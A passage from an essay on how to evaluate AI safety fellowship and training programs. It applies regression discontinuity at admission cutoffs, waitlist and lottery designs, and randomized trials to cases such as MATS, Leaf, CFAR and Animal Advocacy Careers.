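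The audit cites these ratings as evidence that the order of applicants near a cutoff is close to random. That seems plausible, but we can't calculate r from the ratings without knowing how spread out they were. If both sets had a standard deviation of 1.2, the correlation between them would be about 0.35, and if it was 1.5, about 0.58. The researcher also had to guess the first impressions in retrospect, and it is hard to remember having been unimpressed by someone who is now doing well.

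Yale's group found an even weaker relationship. It had scored applicants from 1 to 5 on six criteria after an interview and usually admitted about 15 of them. The organizers later ranked the fellows by how involved they became, from dropping out to becoming president of the group. In four cohorts, the correlations between interview ranking and later involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The organizers had already noticed that some people who barely got in became extremely engaged, and decided to accept everyone above a baseline if they had enough facilitators.

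Several readers objected that this was range restriction again. One compared it to professional basketball, where height doesn't predict pay very well among players because teams have already chosen tall ones. The organizers replied that in some terms they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. This is a reasonable defense, because if the correlation were 0.5 among all interviewees and Yale had admitted the top half, it should still have been about 0.33 among fellows. The four results average −0.05, though each is very imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the autumn 2019 cohort runs from −0.37 to 0.69.

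The London group's scores predicted performance better. The total application score explained about 35% of the variance in the group's measure of fellows' overall performance (a correlation of 0.59). Almost all of that came from the interview, a group discussion much like the sessions the fellows were later judged on. It isn't surprising that people who did well in one discussion did well in others, and this is weak evidence of what they would be doing two years later.

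None of this gives us r for the outcome that matters most in AI safety, which is whether applicants later work in the field. Measuring it properly would require following rejected applicants. A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for a program that screens carefully, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that selection is mostly noise just because scores look uninformative among fellows.

### Leaf's comparison of accepted and narrowly rejected teenagers

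Leaf tries to help talented teenagers, mostly 16 and 17 years old, work out how they can do the most good, and one of its courses is about the dangers of AI. Its 2023 residential program, the Changemakers Fellowship, drew 755 applicants, up from 174 for the previous year's residential. Leaf's director wanted stronger evidence of the program's effect than earlier rounds had provided, so the director and a collaborator, Michael Noetel, followed up with applicants after three months. They compared accepted applicants with those narrowly rejected, controlling statistically for differences between the two groups.

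The study found some signs of benefit, but the director was disappointed that they weren't stronger, given how expensive the program was. The director estimated that the program was about a third as cost-effective as the 2022 residential, despite a larger and stronger pool of applicants. Leaf then stopped prioritizing residential programs indefinitely.

Leaf has published no effect sizes, and its public account doesn't give the number of people in each group or the outcomes they were asked about. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the study measured a small effect fairly precisely or was too small to detect much. The director offers to share a longer internal document on request.

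Selection bias is an unlikely explanation for the disappointing result. If Leaf's admission process selected the more promising teenagers, the comparison should have favored the program, and incomplete controls would have removed only part of that advantage. A real effect could still have been hard to see after three months. Most of the participants hadn't started university, let alone a career, so the study could only measure early signs such as changed plans. Some rejected applicants may also have found similar help elsewhere, since the director thought a few of the most promising fellows had gained about as much from other online programs.

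Leaf had better evidence for moving away from residentials than for the online courses that replaced them. The online courses received 1,563 applications in early 2024 and cost about £250 for each participant who completed the most intensive version. The director was encouraged by the number of applications, the good feedback, and the fact that most participants reported changing their career plans. But participants in an online history course that Leaf ran in late 2023 had reported changes to their university and career plans about as often as participants in the Changemakers Fellowship, and the fellowship had looked disappointing once Leaf compared its participants with rejected applicants. A small effect may well be worth £250 per participant even when it isn't worth the price of a residential. However, Leaf had no comparison with rejected applicants for the online courses, so it was expanding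 them without knowing how large their effect was.

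## Regression discontinuity at the admission cutoff

In the 1950s, American high school students who came close to winning a National Merit Scholarship received a Certificate of Merit if they scored above a cutoff on a qualifying test and a letter of commendation if they scored below it. The certificate brought publicity, and the psychologist Donald Thistlethwaite wanted to know whether this recognition changed what students went on to do. He matched certificate holders with letter recipients from similar backgrounds. The certificate holders won more scholarships from other donors, viewed intellectual life more favorably, and were more likely to plan on a doctorate or a research career.

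In *Regression-Discontinuity Analysis*, Thistlethwaite and Campbell (1960) reexamined the same competition by checking whether each outcome jumped at the qualifying score. The certificate still seemed to help students win other scholarships, but its apparent effect on attitudes disappeared, and the evidence about career plans became ambiguous. The matched groups had probably differed in ways that the background data did not record. The economists Lee and Lemieux credit this paper with introducing the regression discontinuity design.

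### Measuring the jump

Suppose a program scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone who scores at least 70. Among rejected applicants, the share who later work in AI safety rises steadily from 30% at a score of 60 to 40% just below the cutoff. Among accepted applicants, it rises from 48% at the cutoff to 58% at a score of 80. The jump of 8 percentage points at the cutoff is the estimated effect of the program.

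An evaluator who compared simple averages would get a different answer, depending on how many applicants they included. If applicants are spread evenly across the scores, the results are:

| Applicants compared | Rejected | Accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of the cutoff | 35% | 53% | 18 points |
| Within 5 points | 37.5% | 50.5% | 13 points |
| Within 2 points | 39% | 49% | 10 points |
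| Lines extended to the cutoff | 40% | 48% | 8 points |

Narrowing the range removes much of the selection bias, but the gap is still too large within 2 points of the cutoff, and by then few applicants are left. Fitting a line on each side deals with the remaining slope. Both lines can go into one regression:

outcome = a + b × accepted + c × (score − cutoff) + d × accepted × (score − cutoff) + error

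"Accepted" is again 1 or 0, c is the slope among rejected applicants, and d is how much the slope differs among accepted ones. The estimated effect is b, the distance between the two lines at the cutoff. In the example, a is 40, b is 8, c is 1 and d is 0.

This estimate is right if applicants' prospects would have changed smoothly across the cutoff without the program. The evaluator doesn't need to measure motivation or connections. Applicants who score 71 may be slightly more motivated than those who score 69, but a gradual rise in motivation can't produce a sudden jump in jobs.

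The evaluator has to decide how far from the cutoff to look, a distance called the bandwidth. If the bandwidth is wide, the straight lines may miss a curve in the true relationship, which biases the estimate. If it is narrow, a few people's careers can swing the result. According to *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019), findings are often sensitive to this choice, and the most popular method picks the bandwidth that minimizes the estimate's expected squared error, which combines bias and random variation. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) adds that choosing the bandwidth by formula leaves less room for p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

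Curves with many bends tend to behave erratically at the ends of the data, and the cutoff is at the end of both the accepted and the rejected group. *Optimal Bandwidth Choice for Robust Bias Corrected Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) favors straight lines for this reason, although fitting a flexible curve to all the data would avoid choosing a bandwidth.

### Checking that nothing else jumps

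The method fails if someone can decide which side of the cutoff a particular applicant falls on. AI safety applicants rarely know the cutoff, so staff are more likely to cause this problem. For example, a reviewer might raise a promising applicant's score from 69 to 70 to get them in. The group just above the cutoff would then include reviewers' favorites who would otherwise have been just below it.

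An evaluator can check whether reviewers raised some applicants' scores to get them over the cutoff by counting the applicants at each score. If reviewers did this, there will be too few applicants just below the cutoff and too many just above it. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) gives a formal test for a jump in the density of applicants at the cutoff. The test is useless when a program stores only ranks, because each rank has one applicant regardless of how staff ordered them. The evaluator would need the original scores, preferably from before reviewers discussed the borderline cases.

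*The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) also recommends testing for jumps at the cutoff in traits fixed before the admission decision. An evaluator can run the same regression with earlier publications or years of work experience as the outcome. The program can't have changed these, so a jump suggests that applicants on either side of the cutoff weren't comparable. But one jump among many tests could be due to chance, and in a small program the tests could easily miss a real one.

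Neither check detects whether something else also changes at the cutoff. If a program sends everyone it admits to a conference, the estimate includes the effect of the conference. If it refers its best rejected applicants to another fellowship, the estimate is the program's effect relative to that fellowship.

### When crossing the cutoff only improves the odds

Many programs make exceptions. They may admit someone with a low score on a mentor's recommendation, or turn down a high scorer after an interview. Economists call this a fuzzy design, and an evaluator can still use it if the chance of admission jumps at the cutoff. The calculation resembles the earlier one for take-up:

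effect of admission = jump in outcomes ÷ jump in the share admitted

Suppose that 20% of applicants just below the cutoff get in, compared with 60% just above it, and that the share later working in AI safety jumps from 34% to 42%. The 8-point jump in outcomes comes from a 40-point jump in admissions, so the estimated effect of admission is 8 ÷ 0.40, or 20 points. This estimate applies to people who would get in with a score just above the cutoff but not with one just below it. It doesn't measure the effect on applicants whom mentors wanted regardless of their scores.

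This calculation assumes that crossing the cutoff affects careers only through admission and doesn't make anyone less likely to get in. It also needs the admission rate to jump substantially at the cutoff. If the rate rose by only 4 points, the evaluator would divide by 0.04, and a random error of 2 points in the outcomes would become an error of 50 points in the estimate.

### Adapting the method to small programs

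An evaluator with 30 accepted applicants can hardly fit a reliable line to the few closest to the cutoff. An alternative is to treat everyone in a narrow window around the cutoff as if they had been assigned by lottery, and compare the averages. Suppose that 5 of the 8 people just above the cutoff later work in AI safety, compared with 2 of the 8 just below. If the program had no effect, the same seven people would have entered the field anyway, and randomly splitting the 16 into two groups of eight would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 31% of the time. With groups this small, a difference between 63% and 25% is therefore weak evidence that the program had an effect.

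Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2020) criticize this approach in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*. If position within the window were random, average outcomes would be flat on each side of the cutoff, and they seldom are. The evaluator also can't use the data to find a window in which assignment was random, and has to assume that one exists and guess how wide it is.

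One method uses the errors in the scores. Each score measures an applicant's underlying quality with some noise, so two equally good applicants can end up on opposite sides of the cutoff because one had a generous reader. An evaluator who knows how large the noise is can work out how likely applicants of any given quality were to fall on each side. They can then weight the accepted and rejected applicants so that the two groups have nearly the same mix of underlying quality, even though nobody can observe any one person's quality.

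A program could measure the noise by having a second reader score a sample of applications without seeing the first score. If the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 ÷ √2, or 0.5. An applicant whose true quality is 0.25 above the cutoff would then have a 31% chance of scoring below it. MATS used a language model to grade applications in summer 2026, so it could grade them again cheaply, but this would only measure the model's inconsistency. Eckles and colleagues show that underestimating the noise makes the result less precise but doesn't invalidate it.

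The noise must also be unrelated to applicants' prospects once their underlying quality is taken into account. A tired reader's mistakes probably meet this condition. But if one reader gives a higher score because they correctly noticed unusual determination, the difference between the readers' scores helps predict who will succeed.

Eckles and colleagues tried the method on 11,306 South African patients diagnosed with HIV. Under the guidelines at the time, patients received treatment immediately if their count of CD4 immune cells was below 350. Repeated tests on 553 other people showed how noisy these counts are. With lines fitted on each side of the cutoff, the estimated effect of immediate treatment was a 16 percentage point increase in the share of patients still in care a year later (95% confidence interval 8 to 25). The noise-based method gave an increase of 11 points (1 to 21). Both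 estimates suggest a benefit, but the second interval is 20 points wide even with more than 11,000 patients. A fellowship with 2,000 applicants would probably get a much less precise estimate.

The method can also estimate what would happen if the cutoff moved. If a program adds ten places, the effect on the next ten applicants differs slightly from the effect on someone exactly at the current cutoff.

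### Pooling programs

Evaluators can also combine data from several programs. They subtract each program's cutoff from its applicants' scores, so that zero is always the cutoff, and usually need to put the scores on a common scale. They then estimate a single jump in outcomes at zero across all the programs. *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) says this approach is widespread and explains that the result is a weighted average of the effects at the separate cutoffs.

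The pooled estimate gives more weight to programs with more applicants near their cutoffs. If a course with 300 such applicants has an effect of 2 points and a fellowship with 100 has an effect of 14, the pooled estimate will be about 5. A funder who used that figure for both programs would overvalue the course and undervalue the fellowship. The pooled estimate is still useful for testing whether programs of this kind affect borderline applicants at all.

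When groups face different cutoffs, researchers can also estimate effects for some people further from a cutoff. The same paper studies a Colombian student loan program in which two groups of students faced cutoffs of −850 and −571. A student who scored −700 was eligible in the first group but not in the second. Researchers can compare such students if they assume that, without the loans, the gap in outcomes between the two groups would have been the same at every score. AI safety programs could try this when their cutoff changes between rounds, since applicants who score between the two cutoffs would be admitted in one round but not the other.

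Doing this across different programs would be much harder. *Regression Discontinuity Design with Many Thresholds* (2021) estimates effects away from any one cutoff by assuming that people with the same score respond equally, on average, to the same change in treatment, whichever group they belong to. But a score of 3 from ARENA doesn't mean the same thing as a score of 3 from MATS, and a few weeks of lessons aren't the same treatment as months of supervised research.

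### The study proposed in the audit

The September 2026 audit, *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, proposed a pooled regression discontinuity study using records that programs already have. Each program would retrieve its old application scores and look up whether accepted and near-miss applicants were working full-time in AI safety after eighteen months, and what they had published. If the data couldn't support a discontinuity estimate even after pooling, the auditor would compare accepted applicants with near-misses directly.

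Regression discontinuity can work even if applicants who scored 71 are somewhat better than those who scored 69, because the fitted lines account for that trend, as long as there is no sudden change at the cutoff of 70. The auditor says the design needs applicants near the cutoff to be in near-random order, but that stricter condition matters only if cohorts are so small that the evaluator has to compare averages in a window around the cutoff.

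Programs collected the scores to choose participants, and the auditor notes that they shouldn't simply reuse the scores for research. They would need either fresh consent from past applicants or a documented assessment of why the research is legitimate, with names removed from the data. People who are doing well may be more willing to consent, a problem that public career records avoid. The auditor suggests adding a consent checkbox to future application forms.

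One reader of the audit worried that a program could run the analysis itself and share the results only if they were favorable. The best protection would be for programs to give their data to outside researchers who had already published their outcome definitions and their rule for choosing a bandwidth. Before anyone looked up applicants' careers, the programs would also have to agree that the results would be published.

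### The composite-score gate at MATS

The summer 2026 MATS round had a large pool of applicants and a numerical composite score, and MATS planned to pass roughly the top 600 in the Empirical track on to mentors. Passing this stage only let people apply to the mentors' research streams, and most of them still didn't get an offer, so the round is less suited to this design than it first appears.

The gate also had many exceptions. MATS divided the 1,683 applicants to the Empirical track into fifths by composite score:

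| Composite score | Applicants | Reached the mentor stage | Ranked by at least one mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 16% | 0.9% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 30% | 2.7% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 31% | 3.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Top fifth | 338 | 99.7% | 28.7% |

According to the accompanying text, the lowest three fifths essentially never reached the mentors, but the table implies that about 260 of them did. Some advanced by other routes. MATS let 14 people through for being in the top 10% on the coding test, and added 133 whom a language model had recommended to particular streams. Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process, had trained others. A fuzzy design can tolerate exceptions, but it needs a score at which the chance of advancing jumps. These figures are too coarse to distinguish a jump from a steady climb, so MATS would need to plot the chance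 of advancing at much finer intervals.

Even a sharp gate would be useful for regression discontinuity only if crossing it changed applicants' chances of an offer. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looked at the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who advanced in the ordinary way, and mentors ranked none of them. Mentors also ranked none of the 892 applicants whom the gate stopped and who had no special route around it. Crossing the gate therefore seems to have made no difference to borderline applicants' chances.

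However, those 14 applicants probably weren't borderline. Their average composite score was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the 892 rejected applicants averaged 1.78. People just above a cutoff can't score far below the people it excluded, so the 14 may have qualified through a different track, or their stored scores may be wrong. Even if they were borderline, finding that none of the 14 were ranked is compatible with a true rate of around 20%.

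MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, which covers 575 applicants at the mentor stage, says that mentors essentially never ranked applicants in the bottom several tenths by composite score. But its table shows that they ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. Together, that is 33 of 235 people, or 14%, compared with 29% of everyone above them. Some of the 33 may have used the special routes, so we can't tell how well ordinary borderline applicants did.

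Passing the gate could therefore have raised a borderline applicant's chance of being ranked by anywhere from zero to about 19 percentage points. About two thirds of ranked applicants received offers, so the chance of an offer probably rose by at most 13 points. This is better than "almost never", but still a poor basis for a study.

Suppose that scoring above the cutoff raised the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, and that an offer raised the chance of later working in AI safety by 20 points. The share of applicants who later work in AI safety would then be only 2 points higher just above the cutoff than just below it. With 200 applicants on each side, about 30% of whom later entered the field, the margin of error on that difference would be about 9 points. Dividing both numbers by 0.10 gives the estimated effect of an offer as 20 points, plus or minus 90.

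The estimate could also be biased, because crossing the gate may help applicants who don't get into MATS. Half of the applicants in the lowest tenth at the mentor stage had some engagement from a mentor, such as an invitation to an interview or a work test. If an interview led to useful advice or a later job, the calculation would count that benefit as an effect of the fellowship, and dividing by 0.10 would multiply it by ten.

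MATS has been advised to use a hard floor in its autumn 2026 round, at about the 30th to 40th percentile of the applicants who reached mentors this time. If MATS made no exceptions, the floor would give an evaluator a sharper cutoff. It would also exclude some applicants with a real chance, although it is meant to exclude only those without one. About a quarter of the ranked applicants in the percentile table were below the 30th percentile.

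### What mentor rankings could offer

Mentors' rankings are much closer to the final decision. Moving from the top of the waitlist to the last offer can raise an applicant's chance of a place from fairly low to nearly certain. An evaluator could align all the mentors' lists at the last person to receive an offer and compare applicants on either side.

MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that each ranked between 5 and 24 applicants, with 206 places on the lists in total. Comparing the two people just above each stream's cutoff with the two just below it would give at most 50 accepted and 50 rejected applicants, and fewer if some appeared on several lists. If about half of them later entered the field, the margin of error would be around 20 points, which is still large but far smaller than the 90 points at the composite-score gate, where the comparison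 includes four times as many people.

Ranks are a crude measure because they don't show how far apart applicants are. The fourth and fifth people on a list may be almost equal, or the mentor may have been excited about the fourth and barely willing to take the fifth. A list of six is also too short to fit a line on each side of the cutoff, so the evaluator must either pool the lists and assume a common slope or treat the people near the cutoff as if they had been assigned at random.

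We can't judge from the composite score how safe the second assumption is. Its correlation with mentors' rankings ranged from −0.60 to 0.88 and averaged about 0.15. With lists this short, correlations would vary widely by chance. The low average could mean that mentors order their favorite applicants rather haphazardly, which would help the comparison, or that they see something important that isn't in the composite. Recorded scores from interviews and work tests would help the evaluator tell which explanation is right.

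An applicant below one mentor's cutoff can still get an offer from another. The evaluator would therefore have to count offers from any stream and divide the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in those offers. The cutoff can also depend on applicants' choices, because a mentor whose preferred applicant goes elsewhere moves further down the list.

How mentors decide the number of fellows to take also matters. If a mentor has room for three fellows before seeing any applications, the cutoff falls after the third person who accepts, whoever that is. If the mentor planned to take four but stopped at three because the fourth seemed weak, the mentor has placed the cutoff where quality drops, and the comparison will exaggerate the fellowship's effect. MATS could prevent this by recording each mentor's number of places in advance.

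Rankings could also let an evaluator begin with earlier MATS cohorts, whose members have already had time to find jobs. Individual streams did most of the selection in those rounds, so this depends on whether MATS still has their lists. Summer 2026 was the first round with a fully centralized review, and outcomes eighteen months after those decisions won't be available until late 2027.

### Absolute standards

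A commenter who had rated applicants for the bootcamp organization ML4Good disputed the auditor's description of cutoffs as arbitrary, because some programs admit everyone who meets a set standard. Such a program would admit 15 people if 15 of 100 applicants passed, and 25 if 25 passed.

Regression discontinuity can still work when a program admits applicants by a fixed standard. The South African guidelines also used one, and the design worked there because a patient's prospects don't suddenly change at a count of 350. A standard set before anyone reads the applications may be safer than a cutoff chosen afterward, when staff can see whom it would exclude. The design doesn't work if the standard is only a yes-or-no judgment that someone seems good enough, because there is then no score to plot and the rejected applicants are just the people staff thought unsuitable.

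The answer helps the organizers decide whether to lower the admission standard, rather than helping a funder decide whether to pay for more places.

### The long-tail objection

A more serious objection is that borderline applicants may account for little of a program's impact. One commenter suggested that a single person in a cohort of 60 might contribute about half of the cohort's impact. The ML4Good commenter believed, on admittedly rough evidence, that the best three of 15 participants often had more impact than the other 12 combined, and said the program was mostly run for those three.

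The auditor replied that the strongest applicants need a fellowship least, so the program could make its largest difference to people near the cutoff. Their careers may plausibly change the most, but most of the program's value could still come from the strongest applicants. Suppose an exceptional researcher would contribute 100 units of value if she entered the field, and a fellowship raises her chance of entering from 90% to 95%. Her expected contribution rises by 5 units. If a borderline participant would contribute 5 units, and the fellowship raises his chance from 30% to 50%, his expected contribution rises by only 1 unit. A 1-point increase in her chance would add as much value as the 20-point increase in his, and no study of a few hundred applicants could detect a 1-point increase.

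The objection also depends on whether staff can recognize exceptional people when they apply. If they can't, some of those people will be near the cutoff, and a large enough study would include them. The ML4Good commenter thought this was rare, and couldn't recall anyone admitted from the bottom tenth by rating who ended up in the top tenth. But in a cohort of 15, the bottom tenth is only one or two people. Even if ratings were pure noise, with one bottom-tenth person in each of seven cohorts, there would be almost an even chance that none of the seven ended up in the top tenth.

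The study proposed in the audit would not distinguish exceptional people from others in the field, even if they were near the cutoff, because it counts everyone who works full-time in AI safety equally, whether they lead a new organization or struggle in a junior job. An evaluator could use citations instead, but then one highly cited paper could determine the result.

Methods that estimate effects away from the cutoff still don't cover every accepted applicant. Researchers can use noise in the scores to estimate the effect for applicants who could have scored below the cutoff by chance, and a change in the cutoff to estimate it for those who scored between the old cutoff and the new one. Neither method works for an applicant whom every mentor wanted, because that applicant would have been accepted under any of these conditions and no rejected applicant has a similar score.

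## Waitlists and admission lotteries

An admission lottery, unlike a cutoff, can provide a group of rejected applicants as strong as the accepted ones. If a program draws names from everyone it considers good enough, the winners and losers will differ only by chance, even in qualities like motivation that nobody recorded. The estimated effect then applies to everyone in the draw, which can include the applicants every mentor wanted if the program is willing to risk rejecting them.

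Waitlists are more familiar than lotteries, but the word covers several different arrangements, and not all of them involve chance.

### Three kinds of waitlist

The summer 2026 MATS waitlist was a ranked reserve list, so an evaluator can treat the people on it as near-miss applicants and use the methods for an admission cutoff. The evaluator shouldn't compare waitlisted applicants who eventually got in with those who didn't, because programs fill vacancies from the top of a ranked list, so the applicants who got in were already ranked higher.

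The number of vacancies is closer to random. Suppose that two mentors each have three places and a fourth-choice applicant in reserve. If someone declines one mentor's offer, that mentor's fourth choice gets in and the other mentor's doesn't, for reasons that have little to do with either fourth choice. Comparing fourth choices across many mentors could come close to a lottery. The comparison would still be biased if applicants more often turn down less popular mentors, whose fourth choices are probably weaker.

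With a randomly ordered list, the program decides who is qualified, shuffles their names, and makes offers in that order until its places are full. An evaluator can then estimate the average effect on all qualified applicants who would accept an offer, not just borderline ones. The comparison can run for years, but it becomes less informative as people who missed out join the same program or a similar one.

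Under delayed entry, every qualified applicant gets a place and a draw decides who goes first. That makes it the easiest kind of lottery to defend, but the second group serves as a control only until it starts the program. If one group starts a three-month fellowship in January and the other starts in July, the evaluator has three months to compare them after the first group finishes, and few people will have found a research job by then.

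When the control group also attends the fellowship after a delay, comparing the two groups can't measure its long-term effect. If half of each group works in AI safety two years later, the fellowship may have permanently raised the share in both from 25%, or half of each group might have entered the field anyway. The wait can also change what the control group does. Someone with a guaranteed place in July may not bother to apply for jobs in March, which would make the program look more effective than it is.

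### Bias in randomly ordered lists

*Estimating the Effect of Treatments Allocated by Randomized Waiting Lists* (de Chaisemartin and Behaghel, 2020) shows that applicants who received an offer from a randomly ordered list aren't comparable to those who didn't, although comparing them is the obvious analysis. The program keeps making offers until someone takes the last place, so the last person to get an offer is always someone who accepts. This makes people who would accept more common among those with offers than among those without.

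In an example from de Chaisemartin and Behaghel, five applicants compete for three places. Four of them would accept an offer and one would decline. The person who would decline is equally likely to be in any of the five positions:

| Position of the person who would decline | Offers made | Would accept, among those with offers | Would accept, among those without |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second or third | 4 | 75% | 100% |
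| Fourth or fifth | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| Average over all five positions | | 85% | 80% |

The imbalance matters because people who decline often have different prospects from those who accept. Suppose the person who declines has just accepted an AI safety job, the other four each have a 40% chance of entering the field, and the program has no effect. On average, 49% of people with offers will later work in the field, compared with 52% of those without, so the program will appear slightly harmful. If people instead decline because they have lost interest in AI safety, a program with no effect will appear to help.

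The bias can grow when researchers combine many lists. They usually run a regression that compares applicants only with others on the same list, and this gives the most weight to lists where about half of the applicants got an offer. In the example, the lists with three offers get more weight than those with four, and they are the ones where everyone with an offer accepts. For many lists of the same size, the bias in the estimated effect of attending is

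bias = g × (N − T) / (N(T + 1) − S(N + 1))

where N is the number of applicants on each list, T is how many of them would accept, and S is the number of places. The gap g is how much better the people who would accept would do, without the program, than those who would decline. In the example, g is −60 percentage points and the fraction is 1/7, so a program with no effect would seem to lower its participants' chances by almost 9 points.

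Suppose each MATS mentor filled three places by drawing from a shortlist of eight applicants, six of whom would accept. For the same g, the bias would be about 4 points. If each list instead had 40 applicants, 30 of whom would accept, and 20 places, the bias would be 1.4 points. The bias is therefore much larger with many short lists than with a single long one.

To correct the bias, the evaluator gives each person who accepted an offer a weight of 1 − 1/S, where S is the number of places on the list. With three places, the weight is two thirds. This has the same effect as removing one of the people who accepted. In the example, it lowers the average share of people who would accept from 85% to 80% among those with offers, which matches the share among those without. The evaluator then averages the results across lists in proportion to their number of applicants, rather than using the regression's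 weights. The method requires each list to have at least two places and more people who would accept than places.

A simpler solution is to compare the first S names on each list with everyone below them, regardless of who got offers later. The order is random, so this comparison is fair, but some people lower on the list end up attending, which makes the estimate less precise. With 40 applicants, 30 who would accept and 20 places, the estimate's variance is about twice that of the corrected method. The simpler method may be better for a program with one list, because the correction's formula for statistical uncertainty works well only with about 20 lists or more.

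De Chaisemartin and Behaghel found 43 articles that used randomly ordered lists, 22 of which had made the biased comparison. They reanalyzed one, a study of agricultural training for about 1,000 former fighters in Liberia, who had been on 70 lists. The estimated effects on employment barely changed, but the estimated reduction in interest in mercenary work grew from 0.24 to 0.36 on the study's measure and became statistically significant.

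### CFAR's randomized admissions

In the summer of 2012, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) randomly decided which applicants could attend some of its first workshops. It admitted 15, kept 17 as controls, and followed up a year later. CFAR saw no gain in income, happiness or exercise. It had expected to learn little from such a small group, in which only a very large effect on income would have shown up.

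The experiment did find that people who attended became more emotionally stable and scored higher on general self-efficacy, the tendency to see problems as solvable and yourself as capable of solving them. However, CFAR had asked many questions to help it decide which hypotheses to test later. Even if the workshop had no effect, about one in every 20 unrelated measures would show a significant result, and CFAR warned that a result at p = 0.05 would probably be a fluke. The gains on these two personality measures therefore justified little more than another test.

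Even a clear result would have left a large gap between what CFAR measured and its long-term goal, which it described as creating people who can and will solve important problems. Someone could make great progress toward that goal without exercising more, or could take a pay cut to work on such problems.

CFAR talked about randomizing admissions again in 2015, but its main study that year had no control group. Dan Keys, CFAR's research associate, explained in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that a randomized study would have been expensive because it meant finding people who wanted to attend a workshop and then keeping them away for a year. By following only people who attended, CFAR could study a much larger sample. It surveyed participants about a week before their workshop and again about a year later, and 135 of the 196 people who completed the first survey also completed the second.

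Self-efficacy rose by 0.16 standard deviations and emotional stability by 0.13, in line with the 2012 experiment. Happiness, which hadn't visibly improved in 2012, rose by 0.19, and satisfaction with work or school rose by 0.36. Income didn't change. The 2012 experiment was far too small to detect a change in happiness of that size, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The study couldn't directly measure how much the same people would have changed if they had stayed at home, so Keys looked for indirect evidence. The time between the two surveys ranged from about six months to a year and a half. If people had been steadily improving for other reasons, those with a longer gap should have improved more, but they didn't.

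This is reasonable evidence against steady improvement, but it doesn't rule out a quick recovery. Some people may sign up for a workshop because they feel stuck, and feel less stuck six months later whether or not they attend, much as workers' earnings recover after they enroll in job training. Participants did feel less stuck, by 0.31 standard deviations. Keys asked CFAR's staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high or low point in their lives, and the average answer was slightly toward the high end. If that's right, the study may have understated the benefits, but controls who had applied at the same time would have been much better evidence than the staff's impressions.

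A control group wouldn't have solved every problem. The largest improvement, 0.45 standard deviations, was in how often people said they used good approaches to projects, such as planning for obstacles. CFAR teaches that planning for obstacles is a good idea, so alumni may have become keener to say they do it. As Keys points out, comparing them with people who had never been to a workshop wouldn't show whether their behavior had changed or only their answers.

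### Two trials of careers advice

Animal Advocacy Careers ran two larger randomized trials and registered its plans for both in advance. One tested an online course of about nine weeks, which taught ideas from animal advocacy and effective altruism and helped people plan their careers. The other tested a one-hour advising call. For each service, the charity invited about half of the applicants to take part and emailed the rest to apologize that it couldn't provide the service.

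| | Online course | Advising calls |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 321 | 134 |
| Invited | 161 | 68 |
| Used the service | 120 completed at least 10% of the course | 62 had a call |
| Finished the course | 42 | n/a |
| Staff time to set up and run | about 10 weeks | about 15 weeks |

Six months after people applied, the charity surveyed them about their attitudes, career plans, career-related behavior and how much good they expected to do. Among those who gave usable answers, it compared everyone it had invited with everyone it hadn't, so the results estimate the effect of being invited, whether or not people attended.

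For the calls, the difference in career-related behavior was 1.05 points. The share of people who said they had secured a role that could help them do more for animals was about 10 percentage points higher than in the control group. The differences were similar for people who said they had substantially changed how much they donated or volunteered, had several in-depth conversations about their careers, or joined a directory of animal advocates. For changing which nonprofits they supported, the difference was about 20 percentage points. Some of these changes are much easier to bring about than others. For example, an adviser could get someone to join a directory just by mentioning it.

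Invitations to a call also raised people's own estimates of their future impact by 0.48 points. This is equivalent to about a quarter of them moving from "no change or very similar impact" to "somewhat higher impact", or about half of them moving halfway. The course produced a difference of 0.67 points in career plans, mostly because more people had changed their long-term plans or the job they meant to apply for next. The calls produced a similar difference in career plans, but it wasn't statistically significant. Neither service had much effect on attitudes.

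About 75% of the people invited to the course completed at least a tenth of it. If the invitation had no effect on the rest, its effect on those who completed that much was about 0.67 ÷ 0.75, or 0.9 points. Dividing by the 26% who finished would be wrong, because someone who stopped halfway may already have changed their plans.

Animal Advocacy Careers considered the differences impressive, though it had predicted larger ones. It was less sure that the services had caused them, because many people didn't complete the second survey, and dropout was higher in the control group than in the invited group. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they don't stay comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. For example, controls who had just found a good job on their own might have been the least likely to answer a survey from a charity that had turned them away.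 The services would then look more effective than they were.

One reader who had discussed the studies with the charity recalled that the remaining groups also differed in traits recorded before the trial. The services couldn't have caused those differences, so they suggest that the uneven losses mattered. When the research organization Rethink Priorities reanalyzed the data with other methods, the effects were about the same size but none was statistically significant. The charity ran further regressions and found them somewhat reassuring. The trials seem compatible with either useful effects or none.

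The charity also looked up people's jobs on LinkedIn, between 7.5 and 13 months after they had applied. This avoided the uneven dropout from the survey and any temptation to give flattering answers. Animal Advocacy Careers found the results promising for both services, but warned that its classification of jobs was subjective and that most people hadn't had time to act on new plans. The same reader suggested checking LinkedIn again later and having the jobs rated by someone who didn't know who had been invited. This would be cheap, and the groups would still be randomly assigned however long the charity waited, though some of the control group may have used the services by then.

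The charity guessed that the course was slightly more cost-effective, because it took less than a third as much staff time per applicant. Neither trial tested this, since each compared people who had applied for the same service, and the people who applied for calls were already more familiar with effective altruism. To compare the two services fairly, the charity would have had to randomly assign people who were willing to do either.

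### Lotteries for research grants

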